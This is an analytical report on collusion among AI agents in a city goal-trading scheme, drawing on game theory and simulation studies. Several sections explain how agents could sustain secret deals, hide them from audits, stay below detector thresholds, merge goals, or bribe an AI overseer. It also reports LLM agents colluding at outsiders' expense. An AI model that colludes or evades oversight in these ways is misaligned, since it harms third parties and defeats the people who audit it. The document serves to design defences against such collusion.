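Two agents that plan to mislead an auditor, or to exaggerate together under VCG payments, each rely on the other to follow through. No court enforces a side agreement, and an agent that complained to the governance layer about a broken one would reveal its own collusion. The agreement therefore lasts only if each agent does better by keeping it than by breaking it.

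### Why agents might keep a secret deal

Suppose a secret deal pays two agents 10 each per round. An agent that breaks the deal while its partner keeps it gets 15. If both play honestly instead of colluding, each gets 6. With only one round, the deal would fail, since an agent that expects its partner to keep the deal gets more by breaking it.

If the agents expect to meet again, each can threaten never to collude with a cheater again. Let $\delta$, between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the present one. Keeping the deal for ever is worth $10 + 10\delta + 10\delta^2 + \dots$, or $10/(1-\delta)$. Breaking it is worth 15 now and 6 in every later round. The deal can hold if

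$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \ \ge\ 15 + \frac{6\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad \delta \ \ge\ \frac{15-10}{15-6} = \frac{5}{9} \approx 0.56.$$

The weight $\delta$ combines patience with the chance that the same two agents will meet again. If the operator has an even chance of replacing one of them after each round, $\delta$ cannot exceed 0.5. The deal then fails even between agents that care about the future as much as the present. Goal trading makes this safeguard harder to use, because an agent has to stay in place long enough to return the favors it owes.

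Goal trading also gives agents a harsher way to punish betrayal. The betrayed agent can refuse official trades as well as secret ones. If that lowers both agents' payoffs from 6 to 4, the threshold falls to 5/11, or about 0.45. The threat is credible because a trade needs both agents, so once one refuses, the other gains nothing by offering.

Each agent has to meet the condition separately, so whether an equal split can hold depends on the less patient one. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives this result for two sellers that set prices. But agents that can compensate each other can agree on an unequal split instead. Suppose one agent's weight is 0.9 and the other's is 0.5. If each gets 10, the second agent cheats. If the first takes 8 and gives the second 12, and cheating still yields 15, their thresholds become 0.78 and 0.33, so the deal can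 hold.

### Audits and fines

Now suppose there is a chance $q$ in each round that the governance layer discovers the deal, fines each agent $F$ and ends the collusion for good. Harrington (2014), in *Penalties and the deterrence of unlawful collusion*, models cartels in this way. While the deal lasts, each agent gains 4 per round over honest play, minus an expected fine of $qF$. Cheating gains 9 over honest play, but only once. The deal can hold if

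$$\frac{4 - qF}{1-(1-q)\delta} \ \ge\ 9.$$

| Chance of discovery per round | Fine for each agent | Lowest $\delta$ at which the deal can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.56 |
| 20% | none | 0.69 |
| 20% | 10 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 20 | no agreement holds |

In the table, a cheater escapes the fine in the round when it cheats. Harrington assumes that investigators may still catch it in that round, which makes cheating less attractive and lowers the threshold with a fine of 10 from 0.97 to 0.89. A fine of 20 rules out the deal under either assumption, because the expected fine of 4 cancels the whole gain.

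A smaller fine is enough because, as Harrington stresses, the penalty only has to make collusion unstable, not unprofitable. Under the table's assumptions, no deal survives a fine of 11, even though each agent would still gain 1.8 per round if both kept their word.

Penalties that grow with the length of the offence can start lower still. Suppose the fine is 2 for every round the deal has lasted. From the tenth round on, the expected fine cancels the gain. Both agents can foresee that the deal will be over by then, so neither has a reason to keep it in the ninth round. That removes the reason to keep it in the eighth, and so on back to the first. Harrington warns that this works only if the conspirators are far-sighted. Less sophisticated ones might start colluding and stop only when the penalty had grown. Investigators also have to establish how long the deal has run, which is harder when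 the agents have kept it out of the trade record.

If a deal survives, the harm it does depends partly on the form of the penalty. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises an earlier model by Harrington in which fixed fines leave a cartel's long-run price unchanged. In that model, the price falls if investigators are more likely to detect the cartel, or if damages are a larger multiple of the harm.

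The most important assumption behind all these results is that agents want to avoid fines. A fine leaves a company with less money, but a fined agent may only lose points on a score, or its owner may pay. Neither outcome deters the agent unless its training or instructions lead it to avoid the loss. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a set of market simulations in which fining the sellers generally had only a minor effect on collusion.

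The calculation also assumes that the chance of discovery stays the same as agents learn to hide, that auditors never fine innocent agents, and that each agent can see whether its partner kept the deal. The last assumption favours the colluders. If TrafficCore can't tell a broken deal from the effects of bad weather, it will sometimes punish an innocent partner, which makes the deal worth less to both. In the model by Keppo and colleagues, a seller with poor data on its rival can't reliably detect cheating, so the sellers need more patience to collude.

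If the condition is met, a deal could last, but agents may never reach one. They may also reach the same outcome without a deal. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes a mechanism, identified by Banchio and Mantegazza, in which pricing programs that learn side by side make correlated errors in their estimates. These errors keep prices high even though neither program threatens the other. An auditor who looked only for threats and retaliation would miss this mechanism.

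### Agents that read each other's code

Agents that can inspect each other before acting may not need repeated dealings to sustain a secret agreement. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who each submit a computer program that can read the other player's program. Suppose both players in the example above submit this rule: "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect". They would keep the secret deal and get 10 each in a single round. If one player submits a different program, the other program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 6. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the pair of programs is a program equilibrium.

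Tennenholtz proves the much broader result that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome in which every player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could jointly force on it. The theorem doesn't protect outsiders, because they don't submit a program.

Requiring identical text makes the rule brittle, because one extra space would end the cooperation. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a sturdier rule, in which each program cooperates immediately with a small probability and otherwise simulates how the other program would act against it and does the same. Without the small probability of cooperating immediately, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

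Another design, by Critch and colleagues, cooperates only if it can find a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two such programs will both cooperate if they can search long enough for a proof, even though each cooperates only if the other does. No opponent can exploit this program, because it never cooperates without proof.

Today's language models are too large and opaque for proofs like these. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies programs that have only partial information about each other. Its central theorem says that if both players can change what their program does without changing what the other player sees, the stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, at least when neither player chooses at random. For our two agents in a single round,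 the stable outcome is honest play.

Testing an agent from outside leaves this loophole open, because an agent can behave well on every test and differently elsewhere. Human evaluators are familiar with this problem, but it also hinders agents that want to collude, because an agent that has only watched its partner's behaviour can't be sure the partner will keep a secret promise.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated a one-shot dilemma with a small library of simple programs. With narrow exceptions, cooperation increased as the programs learned more about each other. When each could see exactly which program it faced, every simulated population in the main experiment ended in full cooperation. This suggests that, in goal trading, human auditors should be able to inspect the agents but the agents shouldn't be able to inspect one another. The results are more mixed when language models write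 the programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found both cooperative and deceptive strategies.

### Copies that reason alike

Two copies of one model might also collude in a single round without reading each other's code. If an agent expects its partner to reason exactly as it does, it may conclude that either both will keep the deal or both will break it, and that keeping it is better.

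Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory lets an agent treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, while causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes. Since one copy's decision doesn't cause the other's, a causal reasoner breaks the deal even with an exact copy.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, turn the evidential view into a condition. Let $b$ be the probability that the partner makes the same switch if an agent decides to break the deal. Breaking it is then worth $6b + 15(1-b)$, so the deal holds if

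$$10 \ \ge\ 6b + 15(1-b), \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad b \ \ge\ \frac{5}{9}.$$

The threshold is the same as in the repeated game because the prospect of a matching betrayal replaces future punishment. Fines after the event would still lower the value of the deal, but replacing agents between rounds would not help, because the agents don't rely on a later round.

Kundu and colleagues tested nine language models on a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Without this information, all but the oldest model defected essentially every time. When told the score, six models always defected at 0% and reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and not at all at 100%. Each result comes from ten samples, but the differences between models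 are large.

Even poor evidence of similarity influenced the models. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores supposedly derived from random coin tosses or die rolls. When models rated each other's answers and reasoning, they reported high similarity even on a difficult exam where their answers often differed. An agent could therefore trust a partner that is unlike it and be betrayed. But the same mistake might also lead it into a secret deal that a more careful agent would refuse.

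Larger groups are harder to hold together in this way. If each of four partners independently has an 80% chance of reasoning as the agent does, there is only a 41% chance that all four do. Kundu and colleagues found much less cooperation in a game with more than two players. Exact copies also need the same instructions and the same underlying model, and FloodCore and TrafficCore would have different instructions. A city could reduce the remaining risk by running them on different models, or by not telling either agent which model its partner runs on.

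### Agents that merge their goals

Some AI safety writers expect advanced AIs to go further and merge their goals in a "values handshake". Suppose two AIs could fight over resources, and both estimate that the first has a 60% chance of winning. A fight would use up resources and might leave the winner too weak to resist a third party. Instead, both could rewrite themselves to pursue one compromise goal, weighted 60 to 40, or build a successor with that goal and give it their resources. Neither would then have a separate interest that gave it a reason to betray the other.

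Such a merger would be very hard to detect from a trade record. If FloodCore and TrafficCore both adopted the same weighted sum of flood risk and travel delay, each could favour their combined goals in every later decision without owing the other anything or exchanging messages. kanaria007's procedure also ranks actions by a weighted sum of scores, but humans can set those weights. In a merger, the agents would set the weights themselves and could leave out HealthCore and the residents.

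Critics doubt that either AI could verify that the other had really adopted the new goal and had not kept a copy of itself with the old one. Software is easy to copy and hard to trace, so an AI may find it easier than a person to break an agreement. The theorem by Duclaux and colleagues supports this doubt. It shows that if each side can fake the change undetectably, neither can make its own change depend on the other's. Building a successor together would help, since both could watch the construction, but each would still have to surrender its resources.

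Another objection is that AIs may not have goals in a form they can merge. A neural network's goals may be spread through the whole network, with no separate part to extract and average. Defenders of merging reply that an AI need not write its goal as a formula if it can isolate the part of the network that encodes it. They add that AIs with separable goals would coordinate better and outcompete the rest. That reply holds only if developers can build such AIs without making them much less capable, which is uncertain. The AIs would also have to agree on how much weight to give each one's goals, so they would face the same temptation to misstate their goals as Zlotkin and Rosenschein's agents.

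An agent can't merge in this sense if it can't alter its own model or train another. Controlling who can change or train models therefore guards against merging more directly than any search of the trade record.

### Whether diversity breaks up collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes on the future of AI, argues that people can prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) restates an argument from an earlier report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, about systems that answer questions, propose plans and criticise them. He argues that collusion is easier when the systems are few and similar, communicate freely, and meet repeatedly while observing one another's actions. It is also easier if a partial conspiracy is enough to succeed, and if all the systems know that these conditions hold.

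Developers can reverse each condition and often have practical reasons to do so. They can get better answers by having different systems compete and catch more errors by adding critics with different training and opposing objectives. They can limit which systems communicate, give each one only the information its task requires, and use fixed models that don't remember earlier cases.

The benefit of having many critics depends on how independent they are. If each of twenty critics has a 10% chance of exposing a deceptive plan, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all stay silent is about 12%. If they are copies that always decide alike, that chance is 90%.

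Critics of the argument reply that twenty systems much more intelligent than people would recognise that they could all do better by cooperating. Each could predict the others' reasoning, and could cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. Their goals would not have to match. Two AIs that both want control of the same resources may still prefer tossing a coin for them to having humans shut both down. Opposing objectives would rule out a deal only if every gain to one were an equal loss to the other, and developers may not be able to instil goals that precisely.

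Collusion may also be hard to prevent in practice. Leading models learn from much of the same text, so systems from different companies may be less diverse than they appear, and it is hard to restrict communication between systems that operate on the internet. Drexler claims only that developers can find arrangements that resist collusion, so one arrangement that fails does not refute him. But it does show that a proposal needs to specify more than "several AIs check one another."

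Experiments with pricing agents support part of his case. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, all the agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source language model, except those that used an older type of learning program.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| two patient language models | 22% |
| one patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| one with more market data than the other | 7% |
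| a language model and an older type of learning program | 2% to 8% |
| three patient language models | 36% |
| four | 11% |
| five | 3% |
| a larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |

Differences in patience, data and type of program weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller raised prices, and prices came close to the competitive level only with five sellers. Adding agents or making them more diverse is therefore not a reliable way to reduce collusion unless a developer knows which differences matter.

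Goal trading meets most of the conditions Drexler lists as favourable to collusion. The city example has only three agents, they deal with each other repeatedly, and they have to remember past trades. Two of them can also gain at the third's expense, so collusion does not require all three. His remedies would suit the systems that check the trades better than the agents that make them, because a checker can judge a single trade without knowing the parties or remembering earlier trades.

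### When the overseer joins in

A checker helps only if it reports what it finds. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses an organisation with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. In its example, a worker makes parts and an engineer inspects a sample. The principal sees only that the parts arrive, and wants to pay the worker less when the engineer reports many faults.

If the principal can observe every payment, a fixed wage keeps the engineer honest, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the engineer can profit from lying without losing any of that wage. The two then do best to report few faults and share the extra pay. The principal learns nothing from the reports and would do better not to hire an engineer.

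An overseer will stay honest only if it gains more from reporting than the agents can offer for its silence. Suppose the two colluding agents from earlier have $\delta = 0.9$ and face a fine of 10 each. If reported, each agent would pay the fine and lose a gain of 4 in every later round, which is worth $4 \times 0.9/0.1 = 36$ today. If silence would remove all further risk of discovery, the agents could together offer up to 92. The overseer's reward for reporting would have to exceed 92, more than nine times the fine on one agent. Doubling the fine raises the maximum bribe to 112, so heavier penalties also require a larger reward for the overseer.

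The principal can pay a smaller reward if a bribe is hard to deliver. If half the bribe's value is lost in delivery, a reward above 46 is enough. Tirole notes that hidden rewards usually take forms other than money, so an AI overseer could be bribed even if it has no use for money. Agents might give it good ratings or help it with its own task. An overseer that is a copy of the agents might side with them without a bribe, if it reasons as the models in the similarity experiments did.

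Large rewards for reporting may lead the overseer to accuse innocent agents. To discourage this, the principal can reward only findings that someone else confirms, or tie the reward to an outcome that the overseer doesn't control, such as independently measured traffic on the diversion route. Competition authorities also offer leniency to cartel members who inform on the others, so a conspirator may become a source of reports.

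Tirole gives a reason to keep supervisors' postings short. Supervisors and agents who deal with each other for a long time can enforce secret exchanges through repetition. He suggests this helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and why civil servants move between posts. A governance layer could likewise assign a new overseer to each case, though a fresh copy of the same model may behave as its predecessor did. Tirole also expects organisations to rely on impersonal rules, which leave supervisors less discretion to use in secret exchanges. A floor that a simple program enforces has the same advantage.

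An agent can also bribe its overseer to stop monitoring, before there is anything to report. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this case to Tirole's model. After such a bribe, an auditor reviewing the overseer's reports would see no findings and no false statements. The principal could plant known violations and count how many the overseer reports, to learn whether the lack of findings comes from well-behaved agents or from a lazy or bribed overseer.

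## Market simulations with and without enforced rules

To test whether agents collude, researchers usually put them in a simulated market, because economic theory provides benchmarks for comparison. The experimenter sets the costs and demand, then calculates the price sellers would charge if each pursued only its own interest and the price a single owner of all the sellers would charge. Observed prices can then be placed between these two. Goal trading has no such benchmarks, because nobody knows what FloodCore and TrafficCore would have chosen without a secret deal.

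### From pricing programs to language models

Calvano and colleagues (2020) gave the standard demonstration with pairs of Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which price pays best in each situation. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. They also punished undercutting, and the threat of punishment is what keeps sellers to a deal in a repeated game. When Tran and Yu (2026) re-ran that market in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, the programs answered a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the seller that cut first lost money.

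Fish and colleagues (2024) put language models in the same kind of market and again found high prices, though the wording of the prompt affected how high. Lin and colleagues (2024) had two firms choose how much to make of two products. When each firm could make a different product more cheaply, each soon specialised in its cheaper product and left the other to its rival. This happened in all ten runs, although the firms could not send messages and were not instructed to divide the market. Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both name prices. Sellers that could chat also coordinated, but they coordinated less when the experimenters monitored them and restricted their messages.

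Collusion does not appear in every run of a simulation. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let three sellers of an identical product exchange messages over ten rounds. The product cost 10 to make, so competition should have pushed its price down to about 10. They counted a run as collusive if prices kept rising or stayed high. With a plain prompt, one of five runs was collusive. When the prompt advised sellers to value long-term returns, none of the five runs was, but when it also gave them a patient, reward-seeking persona, three of five were. Five runs per prompt are too few to rank the prompts, but the variation shows that a single run without collusion is weak evidence that the sellers won't collude in another.

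How a developer connects the model to the market also matters. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, compared two set-ups. Agents that named one price each round, after seeing the full history of their rival's prices, could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits, and from time to time assigned probabilities to possible prices, moved towards the competitive level when they faced one another. For goal trading, this suggests limiting how much of the trade record agents see. FloodCore has to know what it owes TrafficCore, but it may not need TrafficCore's full history of behaviour.

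### High prices without a cartel

Tran and Yu tested whether sellers were colluding, because a high price does not prove it. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compared the rival's behaviour in the two versions. If the rival responds so strongly that the seller loses money from the cut, the rival is enforcing the high price.

Researchers trained some small language models against a rival that copied their last price, and others against a rival that kept undercutting them. When paired with copies of themselves, both kinds could earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But models trained against the copying rival did not respond when their partner cut its price, so cheating was profitable. Models trained against the undercutting rival could match a cut in full, which made cheating unprofitable in four of nine training runs. An auditor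 who looked only at prices and profits could not have told the two kinds of pair apart.

Of nine agents that Tran and Yu prompted but did not train, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished rivals in the pricing market, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Many of the others seem to have priced by habit. Multiplying every amount of money by ten should leave the relative price unchanged, but it shifted the results for six of the seven agents tested this way with Tran and Yu's own prompt. An operator who fines such an agent for colluding may be punishing it for misreading the market, which a better prompt might fix more easily.

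### A governance layer in a simulated market

The closest test of a governance layer so far is an experiment in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). The same team explains its reasoning in a companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026). They argue that agents that pass every test alone may still collude when they interact, and that audits of single agents will miss this. Because agents may break written instructions when they gain by it, the team wants designers to change the incentives. Their main device is a "governance graph", a public rulebook that specifies who may act, what overseers can observe, which actions are penalized, and how to record and review the evidence.

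The experiment uses Lin and colleagues' market. Two firms make products A and B, with a combined capacity of 100 units per firm and round. If the firms together make $Q$ units of a product, its price is

$$P = 100 - \frac{Q}{2}.$$

Firm 1 can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. Each firm is a language model instructed to maximise long-run profit. It sees up to 30 rounds of history and keeps notes for itself, but it cannot send messages to its rival.

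Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran this market under three regimes. In one, there were no rules. In another, the prompt contained a written prohibition on coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production, with a warning that someone might be watching. In the last, software outside the agents enforced rules in four steps:

1. A detector with fixed thresholds searches the public figures for four signs: the firms change output together, their outputs stay nearly identical for several rounds, one firm dominates a product, or a firm concentrates on one product. The detector is an ordinary program and uses no language model.
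2. If the evidence crosses a threshold, the detector opens a case that cites the rule concerned.
3. A second program applies the response that the rulebook prescribes. The usual sequence is a warning, then fines, then suspension from the market for a few rounds. It cannot impose a penalty that the rulebook doesn't contain.
4. The program adds the case and the penalty to a permanent log, together with a digital fingerprint of the rulebook in force. Each firm's next prompt includes a notice of its own status, its rival's status and how to recover.

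The fines take 35% of a round's profit at first, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum of 200. Two clean rounds earn a credit that lowers the fine by one level.

These penalties are heavy relative to the gain from colluding. Each firm would earn 1,800 per round under perfect collusion and about 1,444 under competition, so the gain is at most 356. The lightest fine would be 630, which makes collusion unprofitable if the chance of a fine in any round is above 56%. At the 75% rate, the chance need only be above 26%.

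### What the enforced rules achieved

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run by how far the firms had divided the market. They measured specialisation as the spread of a firm's output across the two products, divided by its average output per product. They measured concentration by squaring the firms' shares of each product's output and adding the squares. Both measures then become an excess over the competitive level:

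$$\text{excess} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{competitive}}{\text{competitive}}.$$

Under competition, for example, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, which gives a specialisation of 0.27. A firm that makes only one product has a specialisation of 1, which is an excess of about 2.7. The excesses determine a score from 0, for no sign of collusion, to 4. A run needs to pass only one of the two thresholds in the table to reach a score. A run can also score 3 or 4 with a combination of somewhat lower values.

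| Score | Excess specialisation | Excess concentration | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mild | any | any | 11% | 11% | 48% |
| 2, moderate | above 0.25 | above 0.15 | 18% | 20% | 28% |
| 3, strong | above 0.75 | above 0.50 | 21% | 24% | 19% |
| 4, severe | above 1.50 | above 0.80 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Mean score | | | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Each regime had 90 runs, divided equally among six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairings matched a model with itself and three matched different models. Enforced rules lowered the mean score in all six pairings, and mixing models made little difference.

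The written prohibition had no reliable effect. With it, the mean score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

The enforced rules worked by repeatedly correcting firms rather than by deterring collusion altogether. The software penalised or warned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, with the first sanction in about the fifth round. In total it issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Even with these penalties, about a quarter of runs scored 3 or 4.

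### Division is not the same as harm

The detector and the score use the same two measures. The experiment therefore shows only that firms divide the market less when they are fined for it, not that they collude less overall. Firms that found another way to keep prices high would avoid the fines and still score well.

The measures can also flag behaviour that harms nobody. Lin and colleagues reported that firms often settled near 80 units of the cheaper product and 5 of the other. The market's own formulas show what that means for customers:

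| Outcome | Each firm's output, cheaper and dearer product | Price | Joint profit per round | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 46.7 and 26.7 | 63.3 | 2,889 | 0 |
| The division Lin and colleagues saw | 80 and 5 | 57.5 | 2,875 | 4 |
| Perfect collusion | 60 and 0 | 70.0 | 3,600 | 4 |

The division in the middle row scores as severe collusion, yet customers pay less and the firms earn slightly less than under competition. Each firm specialised in what it makes cheaply and produced a lot of it.

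Profits in the governance experiment suggest that many ungoverned runs may have looked more like the middle row than the bottom one. Without rules, the two firms together earned an average of 79,829 per run. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues quote a notice from round 25, so at least one run reached that round. If runs lasted exactly 25 rounds, the firms earned about 11% more than they would have under competition. If runs lasted 28 rounds or more, they earned less than they would have under competition. The enforced rules clearly changed how the firms behaved, but it is much less clear that the rules protected customers.

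It is also hard to tell which part of the enforcement mattered. Besides announcing penalties, the notices included advice to diversify across products, updated every round, and a count of each firm's clean rounds. The written prohibition also banned specialising, but gave firms no feedback when they specialised. A fourth regime, with the notices but no fines, would have separated the effect of the fines from that of the feedback. If most of the effect came from feedback, a governance layer could rely on it where fines matter little to the agents.

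### Other tests of instructions and penalties

Keppo and colleagues found that a written instruction had a very different effect. In their pricing market, two patient sellers running on GPT-5-mini charged 57% more than the competitive price. With a simple instruction to avoid collusion, they charged 29% less than the competitive price, close to cost. Each condition had only five runs, but the effect is too large to dismiss. GPT-5-mini is also the model whose score rose under the written prohibition.

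One possible reason is that the instruction is easier to follow in a pricing market. A seller there can comply by cutting its price, while a firm in the quantity market has to work out that it should make more of the product that earns it less. The pricing agents also went too far, giving up profits they could have made while competing honestly. Goal-trading agents given an equally blunt instruction might refuse trades that would help everyone.

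Penalties also have mixed results. Fines had little effect in the pricing simulations in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, which left the fines to a language model acting as a warden. The fines came to a few percent of overall profit, which may have been too small to outweigh the gains from high prices.

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, adapted the detector and the ladder of penalties to a market that looks more like goal trading. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 bartered three goods for 200 rounds without money, and any agent could take a partner's goods and deliver nothing. As the rounds went on, Ng and Shen added up to 16 programs that always cheated. Their outcome measure was the total benefit to an average honest agent:

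| Rules | Total benefit |
|---|---|
| a neutral program carries out both sides of a trade if the parties agree to use it | 1,556 |
| agents can cut ties with cheats and find new partners | 1,352 |
| detector and ladder of penalties | 1,288 |
| no rules, only messages | 1,209 |
| binding contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| agents pay to punish one another | 685 |

The ladder did only 7% better than no rules, and because each set of rules was run only once, the difference could be chance. Still, the ladder's advantage appeared only after the cheats arrived, which is when we would expect it. The neutral program did best because neither party could cheat once both had handed it the trade. A similar program could ensure that FloodCore repays TrafficCore. But it would carry out a trade that harms the residents just as reliably, and Ng and Shen did not test for deals at a third party's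 expense.

Evidence on newer models is limited. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash were small, fast models even by 2025 standards, so the governance experiment is weak evidence of how the strongest agents of late 2026 would respond to the same rules. More capable agents might understand the penalties better and comply sooner, or they might find the thresholds and stay just below them. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) piloted a pricing market and a double auction with the more recent GPT-6-Luna, but neither gave a usable test. New agents did not start out competing, so Cahyono could not distinguish collusion that persisted from behaviour the agents would have shown anyway.

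In Cahyono's main experiment, which used a shared task, a penalty that began only after agents had started to collude had no significant effect. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues enforced their rules from the first round, so their result may not apply to a city that adds penalties after its agents have built up a history of favours.

### How far the result carries to goal trading

Dividing a market is much like a goal trade. Each firm gives up a product that matters less to it, and in return its rival leaves it the one that matters more. A detector that triggers fines for this pattern would also penalize FloodCore and TrafficCore for giving way to each other, as they are meant to under the Goal Trade Proposal. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect that designers could keep the ladder of penalties and the log in other settings and replace only the detector. That seems right, but replacing the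 detector is the hard part, because in a goal-trading system it would have to measure harm to outsiders without a formula for the competitive outcome to compare against.

The simulated market also gives the overseer unusually good evidence. The software that runs the market computes every quantity, price and profit, so the firms cannot misreport them, whereas a goal-trading system depends on scores that agents report themselves. The firms also have no private channel for side agreements that the log would miss. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that studies of this kind often have only two agents and a fixed way of interacting. With only two firms, there is no third firm for them to join against.

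Fines would also be harder to use. They cut directly into the firms' profit, but a governance layer could only penalize FloodCore by increasing flood risk if it let the city flood. It could instead lower FloodCore's priority in later trades, as kanaria007 proposes for agents that misreport, but that would leave the city less protected from floods, so the public would bear part of the penalty.

Huang and colleagues ran a small experiment that comes closer to agents trading favours to an outsider's disadvantage. Agents A, B and C queued in that order for one processor. Each needed it for a six-hour stage and later for a four-hour stage. Only the first 20 hours were cheap, and no agent could afford the rate after that. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue.

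Without favours, all three agents would complete their first stage in 18 hours, and the two cheap hours left would be too few for a second stage. But if A moves C ahead of B, and C then returns the favour, A and C can both finish in exactly 20 hours while B never starts. A used its first favour in four of six trials, each time for C. C favoured A in four of the six trials and B in the other two. Its explanations included "By reciprocating, I solidify a powerful alliance."

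Huang and colleagues then charged 80 dollars per favour. The alliance became temporary, and fewer runs ended with two agents taking all the cheap time. Typically A finished both stages and C only one. Under the game's rules, that outcome uses 16 of the 20 cheap hours, and the remaining four are too few for B's first stage. C therefore lost its second stage because of the fee, and B gained nothing. The 20 hours fit only two complete jobs, so one agent had to go without in any case. In a goal trade, A and C could have promised B priority in the next cheap period, but this game had no next period, and they had no reason to offer B anything.

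## Experiments with agents working on a shared task

Firms in a market are supposed to compete, so an observer has to decide how much cooperation between them is too much. This is easier to judge when a team of agents shares one objective, because a subgroup that serves itself at the team's expense has departed from the task. Goal trading falls somewhere in between, because FloodCore and TrafficCore have separate goals but the city wants one good decision from them.

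### Measuring a coalition's advantage

*Colosseum* tests teams of language models on three shared tasks. In the hospital task, each agent schedules patients for one department, such as radiology or surgery, and patients must pass through several departments in order. A separate agent, the resource provisioner, moves supplies such as anaesthetics between hospitals. In the software task, each agent acts for an engineer with private skills and limited hours, and claims one ticket, a small piece of work, from a shared list. The team gains points for finished and urgent tickets and loses points for effort and duplicate claims. In the meeting task, agents look for times that suit people with private commitments. The agents exchange messages for several rounds, then make their choices.

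Because the researchers wrote the scoring rules, they can calculate the best result the team could have achieved. The gap between that result and the actual one is the team's regret. A low team regret can still hide a subgroup that did well at the others' expense, so the researchers also calculate a regret for each agent:

$$\delta_i = \max_{x_i'} r_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - r_i(x_i, x_{-i}).$$

Here $r_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the score, $x_i$ is the choice it made, $x_i'$ is any choice it could have made, and $x_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's choices. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the outsiders minus the average regret of the coalition's members. Suppose A and B share a private channel, and C and D do not:

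| Agent | Best score available, given the others' choices | Actual score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The average regret is 0.5 for A and B and 4 for C and D, so the coalition advantage is 3.5. A and B came much closer to their own best results than C and D did. Because an agreement, skill or luck could explain this, the researchers compare the result with runs in which no agent has a private channel.

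The formula can miss collusion because it takes everyone else's choices as given. Suppose A and B agree to claim the two best tickets, and C and D then do as well as they can with the rest. If the loss from a duplicate claim exceeds the gain from a better ticket, C and D had no better choice, so their regret is zero. The coalition advantage then cannot be above zero, even though the agreement worked. An auditor of goal trades has a similar problem if the baseline changes after every deal.

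*Colosseum* uses another language model, GPT-5.4, to rate the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The paper calls collusion in both messages and actions "direct", collusion only in messages "attempted", and collusion only in actions "hidden".

### A private channel without instructions to collude

In the main experiment, the researchers chose two agents at random, gave them a private channel described in neutral terms, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They tested nineteen models, each on ten randomised versions of the task, with and without the channel.

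The coalition advantage rose in eleven of the nineteen models (57.89%), but the talk score rose by at least one point in only two (10.53%). Taken at face value, these figures suggest that agents often collude in their actions while their messages look innocent. If so, reading messages would be an unreliable way to catch side agreements.

The significance tests in the paper's appendix do not support this reading. The two percentages use different thresholds, since any rise in advantage counts, however small, while talk has to rise by a full point. If the channel had no effect on actions, random variation would still raise the advantage in about half of the models. Nineteen tosses of a fair coin give eleven or more heads about a third of the time. The average changes are more informative:

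| Measure | Average change with a private channel | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage | +0.31 | −0.52 to +1.19 |
| Talk score | +0.51 | +0.35 to +0.71 |

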